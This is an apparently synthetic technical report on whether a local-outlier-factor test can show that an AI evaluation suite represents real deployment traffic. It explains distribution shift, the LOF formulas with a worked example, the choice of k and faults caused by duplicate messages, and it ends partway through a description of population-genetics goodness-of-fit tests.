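# Can a local-density outlier test show that an AI evaluation suite represents deployment?

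## What it means for an evaluation suite to represent deployment

An evaluation suite is a fixed set of test inputs on which a developer scores an AI system, usually before release. Suppose a company runs a new assistant on a suite of 1,000 prompts and judges 10 of the answers to be failures. The company reports a failure rate of 1% and wants to know whether its users will see the same rate. They may not. According to *A five step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap* on the OECD's AI site, the 2026 International AI Safety Report concluded that today's evaluation techniques often fail to predict real-world performance.

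Part of the company's uncertainty is ordinary sampling noise. Ten failures in 1,000 tries are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.5% to 1.8% (a 95% confidence interval), and a bigger suite would narrow the range. But the interval applies only to further prompts of the same sort as those in the suite, and it assumes the suite is a random sample of such prompts. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by NIST, the US standards institute, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, or performance on one fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, or performance across a broader population of similar questions. Its comparison on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, gives wider intervals for generalized accuracy because the questions themselves now count as a sample. Some pairs of models may therefore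 differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. Even generalized accuracy measures performance on questions similar to the benchmark's, rather than on the questions users ask.

### From the suite's average to the users' average

Let Q be the distribution of inputs in the suite, meaning which kinds of input it contains and how often each occurs. Let P be the deployment distribution, meaning the same for the inputs the system receives in real use. A developer knows P only through samples, such as logs of past conversations. Let h(x) equal 1 if the system fails on input x and 0 if it does not. The suite estimates E_Q[h], the average of h over Q, but the company wants E_P[h], the average over P.

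Suppose 800 of a suite's 1,000 prompts concern coding and 200 concern health, and the assistant fails on 4 of the coding prompts (0.5%) and 6 of the health prompts (3%). It fails on 10 prompts overall, or 1%. If 60% of real users' prompts concern health and the rest concern coding, the failure rate in deployment is 0.4 × 0.5% + 0.6 × 3% = 2%. This is twice the rate in the test, even though the assistant's failure rate on each topic is unchanged.

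Inferring E_P[h] from E_Q[h] requires an assumption that links the two distributions. The simplest is that Q equals P. Another is that the assistant fails equally often on every kind of input, so the mix does not matter, but few developers would want to rely on that. A weaker assumption is that Q and P are close, which gives a weaker result. Because h lies between 0 and 1, the two averages cannot differ by more than the total variation distance between Q and P, which is the largest gap between the probabilities that Q and P give to any one set of inputs. In the coding and health example, this distance is 0.4, so the guarantee is only that the deployment rate is no higher than 41%, which is nearly useless.

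Without an assumption linking the suite to deployment, a perfect score on the suite guarantees nothing about deployment. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives the extreme case, in which all the failures lie in a region of inputs that makes up nearly all of deployment but that the suite almost never samples. By Kaur's calculation, zero failures in 520 prompts puts the failure rate on the suite's distribution, Q, below 0.57% with 95% confidence, but puts no upper limit on the rate on the deployment distribution, P. According to Kaur, any inference from test to deployment requires three things: enough prompts to detect the differences that matter, inputs that represent deployment, and good behaviour that carries over to prompts outside the test. A test of representativeness would have to check the second requirement, which Kaur calls "distributional validity".

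The gap between Q and P can be very large in practice. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) contains two harassment figures for the same model. On prompts that OpenAI chose for their difficulty, the model stayed within policy 82.2% of the time, so it broke policy in about 18% of cases. On conversations broadly representative of recent ChatGPT traffic, OpenAI estimated that about 0.056% of turns would potentially violate the harassment policy, a rate about 300 times lower. OpenAI calls the traffic estimate experimental and sometimes significantly biased, but a bias would have to be enormous to close this gap.

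A suite that misestimates how often a model fails with users may also fail to predict whether a new model will do better or worse. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) looked at types of disallowed content whose real frequency had changed by a factor of 1.5 or more between OpenAI models. Difficult prompts predicted the direction of the change in 7 of 13 cases, which is about what chance would give. Replaying a sample of ordinary traffic through the new model predicted it in 12 of 13, though 13 cases is a small sample.

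Comparing a suite with P also requires specifying which deployment P describes. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) treats the deployment distribution as part of the evaluation claim, as in automated driving, where tests under certain weather, road and traffic conditions support conclusions about those conditions only. A 1% failure rate for an assistant in a bank is a different claim from a 1% failure rate for the same assistant in a hospital. P also changes with the model. A benchmark has a fixed list of prompts, but in real use people respond to what the model has just written. *When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) formalizes this as a prompt distribution that the model and user generate together. Logs from last year's model therefore only approximate the traffic that this year's model will receive.

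### Strangeness, coverage and proportion

People who call a suite "representative" may have any of three claims in mind:

- No test prompt is strange. Each one resembles something that users really send.
- The suite has **coverage**: every kind of input found in deployment appears somewhere in it, in whatever proportion.
- The suite has **representativeness**: it contains the kinds of input in about the proportions found in deployment, so that Q is close to P.

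To illustrate the differences, suppose 70% of the traffic to a bank's support assistant is account questions, 25% is card disputes and 5% is fraud reports.

| Suite of 1,000 prompts | Free of strange prompts? | Every kind covered? | Proportions right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 account questions | Yes | No | No |
| 334 account questions, 333 disputes, 333 fraud reports | Yes | Yes | No |
| 700 account questions, 250 disputes, 50 fraud reports | Yes | Yes | Yes |
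| 690 account questions, 245 disputes, 45 fraud reports, 20 messages in Morse code | No | Yes | Roughly |

If no prompt is strange, each failure the company finds is on something a customer might plausibly type. Coverage lets the company measure a failure rate for each kind of request, provided it has enough prompts of each. The company can treat the suite's overall average as an estimate of what customers will see only if the suite is representative.

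Improving a suite's coverage can also make it less representative. Suppose one in 10,000 messages contains a certain kind of request. A random sample of 1,000 messages is representative of the traffic, but it has about a 90% chance of containing no such request. If a company includes ten of them in a suite of 1,000, it over-represents them a hundredfold. Engineers who test self-driving cars make this trade-off knowingly. *Uncertainty-Aware Measurement of Scenario Suite Representativeness for Autonomous Systems* (2025) uses a suite of 1,600 driving scenarios that gives adverse weather 1.4 times its weight relative to clear conditions, and measures how far this moves the suite from real driving.

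Some of the confusion arises because people use "representative" in different senses. *Beyond Benchmark Islands* (2026) uses it for a suite that covers both frequent workflows and rare, high-impact failures, choosing regions of the test space partly by how often they arise and partly by how severe a failure there would be. Such a suite may well be better for finding failures. In this report's terms, though, it has coverage with extra weight on severity, so its average score is not the average that users experience.

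All three claims also depend on how finely inputs are divided into kinds. Almost any suite covers banking questions if they count as a single kind, but if every distinct wording is its own kind, no suite can cover them all. One way to avoid this problem is to measure distances between texts instead of sorting them into kinds.

### Embeddings, outliers and hypothesis tests

An embedding is a list of numbers that a model produces to represent a text, so that a computer can calculate how far apart two texts are. "How do I reset my password?" and "I'm locked out of my account" share hardly any words, but a good embedding puts them close together and puts a request for a sonnet about rain far from both. Kaur used a small embedding model to compare two well-known sets of harmful requests with 9,089 real user queries.

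Once texts are points in a space, outlier detection can look for points that sit apart from the rest. In a year of the bank's support messages, a message in Morse code would be an outlier. Statisticians sometimes reserve "outlier detection" for finding odd points within a dataset and use "novelty detection" for finding new points that don't resemble it. By that distinction, comparing test prompts with a separate sample of traffic is novelty detection.

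A hypothesis test gives a rule for deciding how far apart is too far. It starts from a null hypothesis, a definite claim that the data might contradict. Suppose the company bought its assistant from a supplier who promised a failure rate of 0.5% on prompts like these, and takes that promise as the null hypothesis. The p-value is the probability, if the null hypothesis is true, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed. At a true rate of 0.5%, ten or more failures in 1,000 prompts would occur about 3% of the time, so the p-value is about 0.03. This is below the conventional 5% threshold, so the company rejects the supplier's claim.

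Power is the probability that a test rejects its null hypothesis when a given alternative is true, and it is often lower than people expect. Kaur finds that AdvBench, a widely cited set of 520 harmful requests, would detect that a new model had halved a harm rate of 1% only 22.6% of the time. Reaching 80% power would take roughly 3,679 prompts for each model. When power is this low, a large p-value is weak evidence for the null hypothesis, because the test would probably have produced one whether or not the null hypothesis was true.

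### The proposal and its source

Under the proposal, the company embeds a sample of its deployment traffic and the prompts in its suite. It then gives each test prompt a local outlier factor (LOF), a score that compares how crowded the prompt's surroundings are with how crowded its neighbours' surroundings are. The scores of other, ordinary deployment inputs set the normal range. The test prompts pass if they score within this range, and the company trusts the evaluation results only if the prompts pass.

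The test comes from population genetics. Le Mailloux, Bastide and colleagues (2025), in *Goodness of Fit for Bayesian Generative Models with Applications in Population Genetics*, work with models of how populations split, mixed and grew. They can simulate genetic data from such a model, but they cannot directly calculate how probable the model makes the observed data. So they simulate many datasets and use the local outlier factor (LOF) to test whether the observed dataset is an outlier among them. This is a goodness-of-fit test, meaning it checks whether a model could plausibly have produced the observed data. The paper does not discuss AI evaluation, and no published study appears to apply the test to an evaluation suite.

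A geneticist takes the observed data as given and tests a model against them, simulating more data from the model whenever the test needs it. A company would take its traffic as given and test the suite against it, but is limited to the traffic it has. Even in genetics, Le Mailloux and colleagues suggest viewing goodness-of-fit tests as tools for improving a model step by step "rather than definitive tests of validity".

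Le Mailloux and colleagues offer a "pre-inference" test and a "post-inference" test, names that are likely to mislead readers who come from machine learning. In the paper, "inference" means estimating a model's unknown parameters, such as the size of an ancestral population, from data. In machine learning, as *Words of the Week* on Statistics.com explains, it means applying a trained model to new data to make predictions. The pre-inference test checks whether observed data fit a model averaged over all its parameter values, before anyone has estimated those values. It does not inspect a prompt before the assistant answers it. The post-inference test checks, after estimation, whether held-out data fit the model at its best-fitting parameter value.

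### Suites that are not meant to mirror ordinary use

Some suites, especially red-team suites, differ from everyday traffic on purpose. Red-teamers write or select prompts to make a system misbehave. Williams and colleagues describe two goals that developers pursue with the same evaluations: to stress-test a model in rare situations, and to learn which misbehaviours will occur in deployment and how often. Q needs to be close to P only for estimating how often misbehaviours will occur.

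Developers sometimes say that an evaluation suite does not represent deployment. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a fixed set of prompts that attacker models generated to break the safety training of earlier GPT models. It notes that those earlier models' scores on the set do not represent their performance on production traffic, and it gives similar warnings about OpenAI's difficult prompts and its tests for users under 18. Developers keep such suites partly because rare failures have to be searched for deliberately. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations is unlikely to appear in a run of one million, as OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) points out.

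Kaur notes that deployment is a mixture that includes deliberate attacks as well as ordinary use. A red-team suite could therefore still represent part of deployment if its prompts are far from everyday conversation but close to what real attackers send, as its designers intend. Checking this would require comparing the suite with a large collection of real attacks, and Kaur knows of none that is publicly available.

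## How the local outlier factor differs from nearest-neighbour distance

The simplest way to judge whether a test prompt is unusual is to measure its distance from the nearest real messages. But some kinds of message are much more alike than others. Thousands of a bank's customers ask to reset a password in nearly the same words, while complaints vary widely. A distance that is normal between two complaints would therefore be unusual between two password requests.

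The local outlier factor (LOF) allows for this by comparing a point's distance from its neighbours with the usual distances between points nearby. Breunig, Kriegel and colleagues (2000) introduced the score in *LOF* to find odd records within a single dataset. The proposed test of evaluation suites needs Le Mailloux and colleagues' version, which scores a new point against a separate reference sample.

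### From distances to a score

Let x be a test point, o a point in the reference sample and d(x, o) the distance between them. The user picks a whole number k, and N_k(x) is the set of the k reference points nearest to x. Four definitions lead to LOF.

The **k-distance** of a reference point o, written D_k(o), is the distance from o to its k-th nearest neighbour in the reference sample, not counting o itself. It is smaller where the sample is denser, so it gives a local scale for judging whether another point is close to o.

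The **reachability distance** from x to o is the ordinary distance, except that it cannot fall below o's k-distance:

reach_k(x, o) = max{ D_k(o), d(x, o) }

Without this floor, two points in a cluster that happen to lie almost on top of each other would make the area look far denser than it is. Breunig and colleagues added the floor to damp such fluctuations, and a larger k damps them more. *Dimensionality-Aware Outlier Detection* (Anderberg, Bailey and colleagues, 2024) describes a simplified LOF that omits the floor and estimates density as one over the k-distance. This saves a round of neighbour searches but makes the estimate less stable.

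The **local reachability density** of x is one over its average reachability distance to its k nearest neighbours:

lrd_k(x) = 1 / [ (1/k) × Σ reach_k(x, o) ], summing over o in N_k(x)

This step turns distance into crowding. If a point's neighbours are half as far away, its density is twice as high.

**LOF** is the average density of the neighbours divided by the point's own density:

LOF_k(x) = [ (1/k) × Σ lrd_k(o) ] / lrd_k(x), summing over o in N_k(x)

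A value near 1 means x is about as close to its neighbours as they are to theirs. A value well above 1 means x is much farther from its neighbours than they are from theirs, and a value below 1 means it is closer.

The **kNN distance** takes a single step, which is to average the plain distances:

kNN_k(x) = (1/k) × Σ d(x, o), summing over o in N_k(x)

The kNN distance here is the mean distance from a point to its k nearest neighbours, though some people use the distance to the k-th neighbour alone. Le Mailloux and colleagues point out that without the floor in the reachability distance, the local density would be exactly one over the kNN distance. LOF would then be the average, over x's neighbours, of x's kNN distance divided by the neighbour's. So apart from some smoothing, the two scores differ only in that LOF divides by the neighbours' kNN distances.

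These formulas take only distances as input, so LOF works on any data for which someone can define a distance, but a poor distance will give poor results. Maus (2026), in *Comparison of Outlier Detection Algorithms on String Data*, ran LOF directly on short pieces of text, measuring distance as the number of single-character edits that turn one into another. By this measure, the date "2000-01-01" is closer to the phrase "200th time" (7 edits) than to the date "1999-12-30" (8 edits).

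### A worked example

Ten reference points on a line form two groups of five. The tight group sits at 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, and the loose group at 10, 12, 14, 16 and 18. The test points are 1.0 and 20, and k = 2.

The two nearest neighbours of 1.0 are 0.4 and 0.3, at distances of 0.6 and 0.7. Both exceed the floor, because 0.4 and 0.3 have k-distances of only 0.2 and 0.1. The average reachability distance of 1.0 is therefore 0.65, which gives a density of 1/0.65, or about 1.54. The points 0.4 and 0.3 each have an average reachability distance of 0.15 and a density of about 6.67. The LOF of 1.0 is 6.67 / 1.54, or about 4.3.

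The nearest neighbours of 20 are 18 and 16, at distances of 2 and 4. The floor raises the reachability distance from 20 to 18 from 2 to 4, because the second-nearest neighbour of 18 is 4 away from it. The reachability distance from 20 to 16 is also 4, so the average is 4 and the density of 20 is 0.25. The average reachability distance is 3 for both 18 and 16, so each has a density of about 0.33. The LOF of 20 is therefore 0.33 / 0.25, or about 1.3.

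| Test point | Distance to nearest neighbour | kNN distance (k = 2) | Own density | Neighbours' density | LOF (k = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.65 | 1.54 | 6.67 | 4.3 |
| 20 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 1.3 |

The point at 20 has the larger kNN distance, but the point at 1.0 is much more of an outlier by LOF. This is because LOF divides by the spacing within each group, which kNN distance ignores. Points in the loose group are 2 apart, so 20 is just the next in the series. Points in the tight group are 0.1 apart, so 1.0 lies six times that spacing beyond the last of them.

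This difference matters for a test that uses the reference points' scores. Their kNN distances run from 0.1 to 3, and every point in the loose group has a kNN distance of at least 2, so a distance of 0.65 looks unremarkable. Their LOF values run only from 0.67 to 1.25, so an LOF of 4.3 is far above all of them.

Both rankings are valid. The point at 20 is farther from its nearest neighbour, and the point at 1.0 is more isolated relative to how closely its neighbours are packed. Which ranking to use depends on what the user wants to find.

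Le Mailloux and colleagues show the same disagreement in simulated genetic data with a dense centre and a sparse corner. One test point lay apart from its neighbours, but no farther than points in the sparse corner lie from theirs. The LOF test rejected this point, but the kNN-distance test did not. Neither test rejected a second point, which lay on the border of the dense region. They use cases like the first to explain why LOF generally had greater power in their results.

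### Why no single distance rule will do

Breunig and colleagues describe a dataset in which no distance threshold separates the outliers from the ordinary points. It has 502 points in two dimensions: 400 in a sparse cluster, 100 in a dense cluster, and two outliers. One outlier is far from every other point. The other is just outside the dense cluster, at a distance smaller than the usual gap between neighbours in the sparse cluster.

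The rule they examine calls a point an outlier if at least a given percentage of the dataset lies farther from it than a given distance. The user chooses both numbers. The first stray is easy to catch, but the second is not:

- If the chosen distance is shorter than the second stray's gap from the dense cluster, all 501 other points lie beyond it. But the same holds for each of the 400 points in the sparse cluster, so the rule flags either all of them or none.
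- If the chosen distance is longer than that gap, it starts to take in the dense cluster, and the stray soon has more points within range than many members of the sparse cluster do. Any percentage that flags the stray flags those members too.

Some settings even flag members of the sparse cluster and miss the stray. A bank that used such a rule on its traffic could likewise have to choose between flagging many ordinary complaints and missing an odd prompt close to the password requests.

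LOF avoids this because ordinary points score about 1 in either cluster. Breunig and colleagues prove a version of this in their Lemma 1. The lemma covers points deep inside a cluster, meaning points whose nearest neighbours all belong to the cluster, as do those neighbours' own nearest neighbours. If the largest reachability distance between the cluster's members is 1 + ε times the smallest, any such point has an LOF between 1/(1 + ε) and 1 + ε. For example, if the largest distance is 20% greater than the smallest, LOF must lie between about 0.83 and 1.2.

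The guarantee holds because each density is one over an average of reachability distances, which all lie between the smallest and the largest in the cluster. A ratio of two such densities therefore cannot be more than the largest distance divided by the smallest, or less than the smallest divided by the largest. The guarantee is strong only for a tight cluster. In a wide one, the largest distance stretches from one side to the other, so the limits are too far apart to be useful.

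A second result, Theorem 1, bounds any point's LOF using only the distances around it. The lower bound is the point's smallest reachability distance to a neighbour divided by the largest reachability distance from those neighbours to their own neighbours. The upper bound is the point's largest reachability distance divided by the neighbours' smallest. For the test point at 1.0, the bounds are 0.6/0.2 = 3 and 0.7/0.1 = 7, and the actual LOF is 4.3. The range widens when a point's neighbours come from clusters of different densities. A prompt that combines a password request with a long complaint might well have such neighbours, and its score would then depend heavily on which ones they were.

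### Choosing k

LOF is noisy when k is small. Breunig and colleagues computed it for points drawn from a single bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution and found that the spread of scores stabilised only when k reached 10. With k below 10, points in uniformly distributed data could score well above 1, even though none should count as outliers. So they first advise using a k of at least 10.

Their second concerns cluster size. A point can stand out from a cluster only if the cluster has more than k members. In the worked example, raising k from 2 to 5 lowers the LOF of the test point at 1.0 from 4.3 to exactly 1. Each member of the tight group has only four others near it, so its fifth-nearest neighbour is the point at 10. The members' k-distances therefore jump from 0.2 or less to nearly 10, the floor in the reachability distance rises with them, and the gap of 0.6 no longer affects the score.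 Similarly, if a reference sample holds only five fraud reports, LOF with a k of 20 cannot show that a test prompt is unusual for a fraud report.

A large k also turns whole groups into outliers. Breunig and colleagues illustrate this with clusters of 10, 35 and 500 points. The 10 points are strong outliers when k is between 10 and 35. The 35 points become outliers only when k reaches 45, as their neighbourhoods begin to include members of the 500-point cluster. The upper limit for k should therefore be the size of the largest group the user would still call outliers. For deployment traffic, choosing that limit is partly a policy decision. If a customer's faulty script sent 35 garbled messages, someone has to decide whether test prompts that resemble them count as normal.

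In practice people choose the number of neighbours by rules of thumb. Breunig and colleagues found that a lower limit of 10 to 20 worked well on most of their datasets, and used values from 30 to 50 in their experiments on sports statistics. For the kNN distance, *A Comparative Evaluation of Unsupervised Anomaly Detection Algorithms for Multivariate Data* (2016) recommends a k between 10 and 50. *Outlier detection with Local Outlier Factor (LOF)*, part of the documentation for the widely used machine-learning library scikit-learn, repeats the two limits based on cluster size. It adds that users seldom have the information to apply them, and suggests 20.

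LOF can rise and fall several times as k increases, so Breunig and colleagues recommend computing it for a range of values and keeping the highest. Le Mailloux and colleagues call this "max-LOF" and use every k from 5 to 20:

max-LOF(x) = the largest of LOF_5(x), LOF_6(x), …, LOF_20(x)

Taking the maximum LOF over a range of k keeps a high score that appears at only some values of k. In the worked example, the maximum for k from 2 to 5 would keep the 4.3 that disappears at k = 5. Averaging the scores would lower it, and taking the minimum would discard it.

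Le Mailloux and colleagues present neighbourhood sizes from 5 to 20 as standard advice from Breunig and colleagues, whose lower limit is actually 10. Scores at sizes 5 to 9 are noisier, and taking the maximum score across the range tends to pick out that noise. This need not cause more false alarms if the ordinary points used to set the normal range of scores are scored the same way, because the noise raises their scores too. It could still make a mildly unusual prompt harder to tell apart from those points.

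### Reading the score

There is no general cut-off above which a LOF score marks a point as an outlier. scikit-learn's *LocalOutlierFactor* uses a default of 1.5, attributed to the original paper by Breunig and colleagues. That paper lists the players in a German football dataset who scored above 1.5, but it does not propose 1.5 as a rule for other data. *Establishing a many-cytokine signature via multivariate anomaly detection* (2019), a biomedical paper, notes that there is no agreed cut-off and suggests that a score above 3 is usually enough to count a point as an outlier.

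The choice between 1.5 and 3 as the cut-off can determine whether the test finds any outliers. Of the 375 footballers, five scored above 1.5 and none above 3. The highest score, 1.87, belonged to Michael Preetz, the league's top scorer, who had played the maximum number of games. In ice hockey data from the same paper, the top score was 2.4 on one set of three statistics and 6.0 on another. Taking the maximum over many values of k also raises scores, so a cut-off meant for a single k does not carry over to max-LOF.

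An LOF of 3 is better understood as meaning that a point is about three times as far from its neighbours as they are from theirs. Le Mailloux and colleagues interpret it as a density three times lower than the neighbourhood's, which is correct on a line but not in higher dimensions. Anderberg and colleagues explain that true density is the number of points divided by the volume they occupy, and that volume grows as distance raised to the power of the number of dimensions. On a flat surface, neighbours three times as far away therefore mean a density nine times lower, and the discrepancy grows with every added dimension.

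The proposed test needs no fixed cut-off because other deployment inputs, the calibration sample, set the normal range. These inputs have to be separate from the reference sample because scikit-learn counts a reference point as its own neighbour when the user scores it again, which makes the point look less isolated than it is.

The test prompts are not part of the reference sample, so they are never one another's neighbours, which is an advantage. Suppose a suite contains 50 similar messages in Morse code. If a company pooled the suite with its traffic, those messages would form their own cluster and score about 1 with k = 20. If it scored them against the traffic alone, each would lie far from its nearest neighbours.

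### Duplicates and templated prompts

Real traffic contains many exact copies of messages. An app may have a button that sends "Reset my password", and some users paste the same text repeatedly. If the reference sample has more than k copies of a message, each copy has at least k neighbours at distance zero. Its average reachability distance is then zero, so its density is infinite.

Breunig and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming there are no duplicates, but software has to return some number. In *Fix LocalOutlierFactor's output for data with duplicated samples*, a proposed correction to scikit-learn, HenriqueProj (2024) reports that the library gave such points a density of 10 billion. Points close to the copies then received outlier scores above 10 million.

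This is a serious fault in a test of prompts. Suppose k is 20 and the bank's reference sample includes 30 copies of "Reset my password". A test prompt that reads "Please reset my password" might lie at a distance of 0.05 from all of them, so its density is 1/0.05, or 20. Its LOF is the copies' density of 10 billion divided by 20, which is 500 million, even though the prompt is very ordinary. An exact copy would score 1.

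Max-LOF makes the fault easier to trigger. Its range begins at k = 5, so six copies of a message are enough, and one infinite value makes the maximum infinite. The calibration sample does not solve the problem. Ordinary messages close to the copies also get enormous scores, and if they make up more than 5% of the calibration sample, a test at the 5% level can no longer reject a prompt whose score is high but below theirs.

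HenriqueProj proposed a correction in 2024 that led to a warning, which scikit-learn's *Version 1.6* lists among its changes. An earlier draft would have raised k automatically until it exceeded the number of copies, but the warning leaves the remedy to the user. Maus removes duplicates before computing anything. Breunig and colleagues suggest a variant of the k-distance that counts only neighbours at different locations, which has much the same effect.

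Neither remedy deals with near-copies. "What is the balance of account 4821?" and "What is the balance of account 7730?" are different texts, but their embeddings may be only 0.001 apart. If the reference sample contains enough messages built on that template, a message in a customer's own words at a distance of 0.05 from them would get an LOF of about 50. The company could keep one message per template, but it would have to decide how similar two messages must be to count as the same. Removing copies also discards how often each message was sent, so a message that customers sent 10,000 times would count once.

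### The price of locality

Even if the company keeps every copy that it safely can, LOF discards most of the information about how common each region of the traffic is. In the worked example, the loose group is the tight group stretched by a factor of 20, and stretching every distance by the same factor leaves LOF unchanged. With k = 2, the middle point of each group scores 0.67 and the other four score 1.25, but the kNN distances are 0.1 or 0.15 in the tight group and 2 or 3 in the loose one. Breunig and colleagues found the same effect in a larger dataset, where the points in two uniform clusters of different density all had an LOF of 1. This suited their purpose, because neither cluster contained outliers.

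The kNN distance keeps the difference in density, but density depends on spread as well as frequency. The tight and loose groups have five points each, so their kNN distances differ only because one group is more spread out. When two groups are equally spread out, the one with more messages is denser, and its members have shorter kNN distances.

Suppose account questions and fraud reports take up equally large regions of the embedding space, and the reference sample contains 10,000 account questions and 500 fraud reports. A typical fraud report has a greater kNN distance than a typical account question because fraud reports are rarer. With k = 20, both have an LOF score of about 1. A suite containing only typical fraud reports would therefore get the same unremarkable LOF scores as a suite of typical account questions.

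## The pre-inference and post-inference tests in their original form

Le Mailloux and colleagues designed their tests for points that are each a whole genetic dataset rather than a single text. They can simulate such datasets from a model of population history, but they cannot calculate the model's likelihood, the probability it assigns to the real data at particular parameter values. Calculating it would mean adding up the probabilities of all the family trees that could connect the sampled people, and there are far too many.

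Geneticists therefore work from simulations. They pick parameter values, run the model, compare the simulated data with the real data, and repeat this thousands of times. Approximate Bayesian computation (ABC) is one family of such methods. It can estimate parameters and choose between competing models, but it will choose one even if they all fit poorly. Lemaire, Jay and colleagues (2016), in *Goodness-of-fit statistics for approximate Bayesian computation*, point out that model selection doesn't reveal when this happens. A goodness-of-fit test can, because it compares a single model with the data rather than with other models.

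### Turning a dataset into a point

The raw data are thousands of SNPs, which are positions in the genome where people differ by a single letter. Le Mailloux and colleagues reduce each dataset to 130 summary statistics. Some describe one population, such as the share of sites at which its members do not vary. Others describe two, three or four populations together, such as the genetic distance between a pair. Each dataset, real or simulated, is then a point in a 130-dimensional space, so the geneticist can check whether the real point lies among the simulated ones.

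The quickest check looks at one statistic at a time. *Simulation-Based Inference* (2025), a practical guide, suggests plotting the simulated values of each statistic and seeing whether the observed value falls within their range. It warns that this may miss discrepancies that involve several statistics at once. For example, a height of 1.95 metres and a weight of 45 kilograms are each within the normal range, but a person with both is very unusual. For a more thorough check, the guide suggests training a model to estimate how densely the simulations fill each part of the space, then seeing whether the real data fall where the density is exceptionally low. LOF and the kNN distance also use all the statistics together, but need no training.

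### The pre-inference test

Before looking at the data, the geneticist states how plausible each parameter value is. This is the prior distribution, written π. In one of the paper's models, for instance, the size of each population is equally likely to be anything from 1,000 to 10,000. If f(y | θ) is the likelihood of a dataset y at parameter values θ, then the model and its prior together give y the probability

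p(y) = ∫ f(y | θ) π(θ) dθ

This is the prior predictive distribution, the average of the model over all its parameter values. Nobody can compute the integral, but it is easy to sample from the distribution by drawing parameter values from the prior and running the model once with them.

The null hypothesis of the pre-inference test is that the observed dataset came from p. The test has five steps:

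1. Simulate a few hundred to a few thousand datasets, each with fresh parameter values from the prior, and reduce each one to its summary statistics.
2. Split them at random into a reference half and a calibration half.
3. Compute the observed dataset's score, T(y_obs), against the reference half. Le Mailloux and colleagues use max-LOF, the highest LOF for any k from 5 to 20.
4. Score each calibration dataset y_j against the same reference half.
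5. Take as the p-value the share of calibration datasets that score higher than the observed one:

p-value = (1/N_calib) × (number of calibration datasets with T(y_j) > T(y_obs))

If 12 of 1,000 calibration datasets score higher than the real data, the p-value is 0.012, and the test rejects the model at the 5% level.

A test is well calibrated if it rejects a true null hypothesis at a rate equal to its level, such as 5% of the time at the 5% level. The pre-inference test is well calibrated because, if the null hypothesis is true, the observed dataset is another draw from the distribution that produced the calibration datasets, so its score is equally likely to take any rank among theirs. With 1,000 calibration datasets, the test rejects when 50 or fewer score higher than the observed dataset, which happens under the null hypothesis with probability 51/1,001, or 5.1%.

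The test would also be calibrated if it replaced LOF with another score, such as the kNN distance or even a random number. But the choice of score affects the test's power. With random numbers, the test would reject wrong models only 5% of the time, the same rate at which it rejects correct ones. Le Mailloux and colleagues expected LOF to improve power.

The p-value is an estimate, because it depends on which calibration datasets the computer happened to produce. Its standard error is √(p(1 − p)/N_calib). For a true p-value of 0.05, that is about 0.014 with 250 calibration datasets and 0.004 with 2,500. Le Mailloux and colleagues also measured the uncertainty by splitting the same simulations into halves 500 different ways. This gave wider intervals, probably because each new split also changes the reference half, a source of variation the formula leaves out.

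The null hypothesis covers the prior as well as the model, so a correct model could fail if, for example, a population numbered 20,000 and the prior stopped at 10,000. A very broad prior can let a wrong model pass, because it scatters the simulated datasets so widely that real data can be some way from all of them without looking unusual.

### The nearest-neighbour test that came before

The p-value in the pre-inference test follows one that Lemaire and colleagues introduced in 2016. At the time, researchers usually checked a model's fit by estimating its parameters from the data, simulating new datasets with those estimates, and seeing whether the real data looked unusual in comparison. This uses the real data twice, to fit the model and to judge it. As a result, the p-values bunch around 1/2 even when the model is right, and a p-value of 0.05 no longer has its usual meaning. Lemaire and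 colleagues restored that meaning by treating simulated datasets as if they were real and scoring them the same way.

Their score was the mean distance from the observed dataset to the nearest 1% of simulations, which is a kNN distance with a large k. For one problem they ran 60,000 simulations, so k was 600. They took out one simulation at a time and scored it against all the rest, 1,000 times, instead of setting aside half the simulations for calibration.

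The test was well calibrated, but its power ranged from almost none to almost perfect. When distinguishing a Gaussian distribution from the more sharply peaked Laplace distribution with samples of 50 values, it rejected the wrong distribution 9.5% of the time in one direction and 6.5% in the other, compared with 5% for a test that ignored the data.

In the genetic problems, power depended heavily on which of two models was under test:

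| Model under test | Model that produced the data | Power |
|---|---|---|
| Population shrank sharply (bottleneck) | Population expanded | 53% or 67%, depending on the statistics |
| Population expanded | Population shrank sharply | 18% or 21.5%, depending on the statistics |
| Butterfly populations arose from one mixing event | Two mixing events | 99% |
| Butterfly populations arose from two mixing events | One mixing event | 19.5% |

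Lemaire and colleagues attribute the butterfly results to model flexibility. A model with two separate mixing events can reproduce most data from a single event, but a one-event model cannot reproduce data from two. So a wrong model that is flexible enough will usually pass.

Lemaire and colleagues also tried scoring a dataset by its distance from simulations at parameter values estimated from that dataset. This raised the power to reject the Gaussian distribution from 9.5% to 51.5%, but made little difference when they tested the bottleneck and expansion models. It also required a lot of computation, because each of the 1,000 comparison datasets would need its own 100 simulations, or 100,000 in all. Le Mailloux and colleagues kept the test that needed less computation and replaced its score with LOF. For a test after estimation, they designed a new one with a different null hypothesis.

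### The post-inference test

A model can be right about the structure of a population's history even if most of the parameter values in its prior are wrong. The post-inference test therefore looks only at the model's best-fitting parameter value, θ*. If F is the true distribution of the data, then θ* is the value at which the model comes closest to F:

θ* = the θ that minimises KL[F ‖ f(· | θ)]

Here KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how badly one distribution approximates another and is zero only if they are the same. The null hypothesis is that F equals f(· | θ*), meaning that the model fits exactly at its best parameter value. If the model is right, θ* is the true parameter value.

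If geneticists knew θ*, they could simulate at that value and run the same test as before. They can only estimate θ*, so they simulate from the posterior distribution, which gives the plausibility of each parameter value given the data. With enough data, the posterior narrows around θ*, and simulating from it becomes nearly the same as simulating at θ*.

To avoid using the same data for both estimation and testing, Le Mailloux and colleagues follow an existing method, the holdout predictive check. They split the data into y_obs, which they use to find the posterior, and y_new, which they keep for the test. The simplest version works as follows:

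1. Simulate 50,000 or 100,000 datasets with parameter values from the prior.
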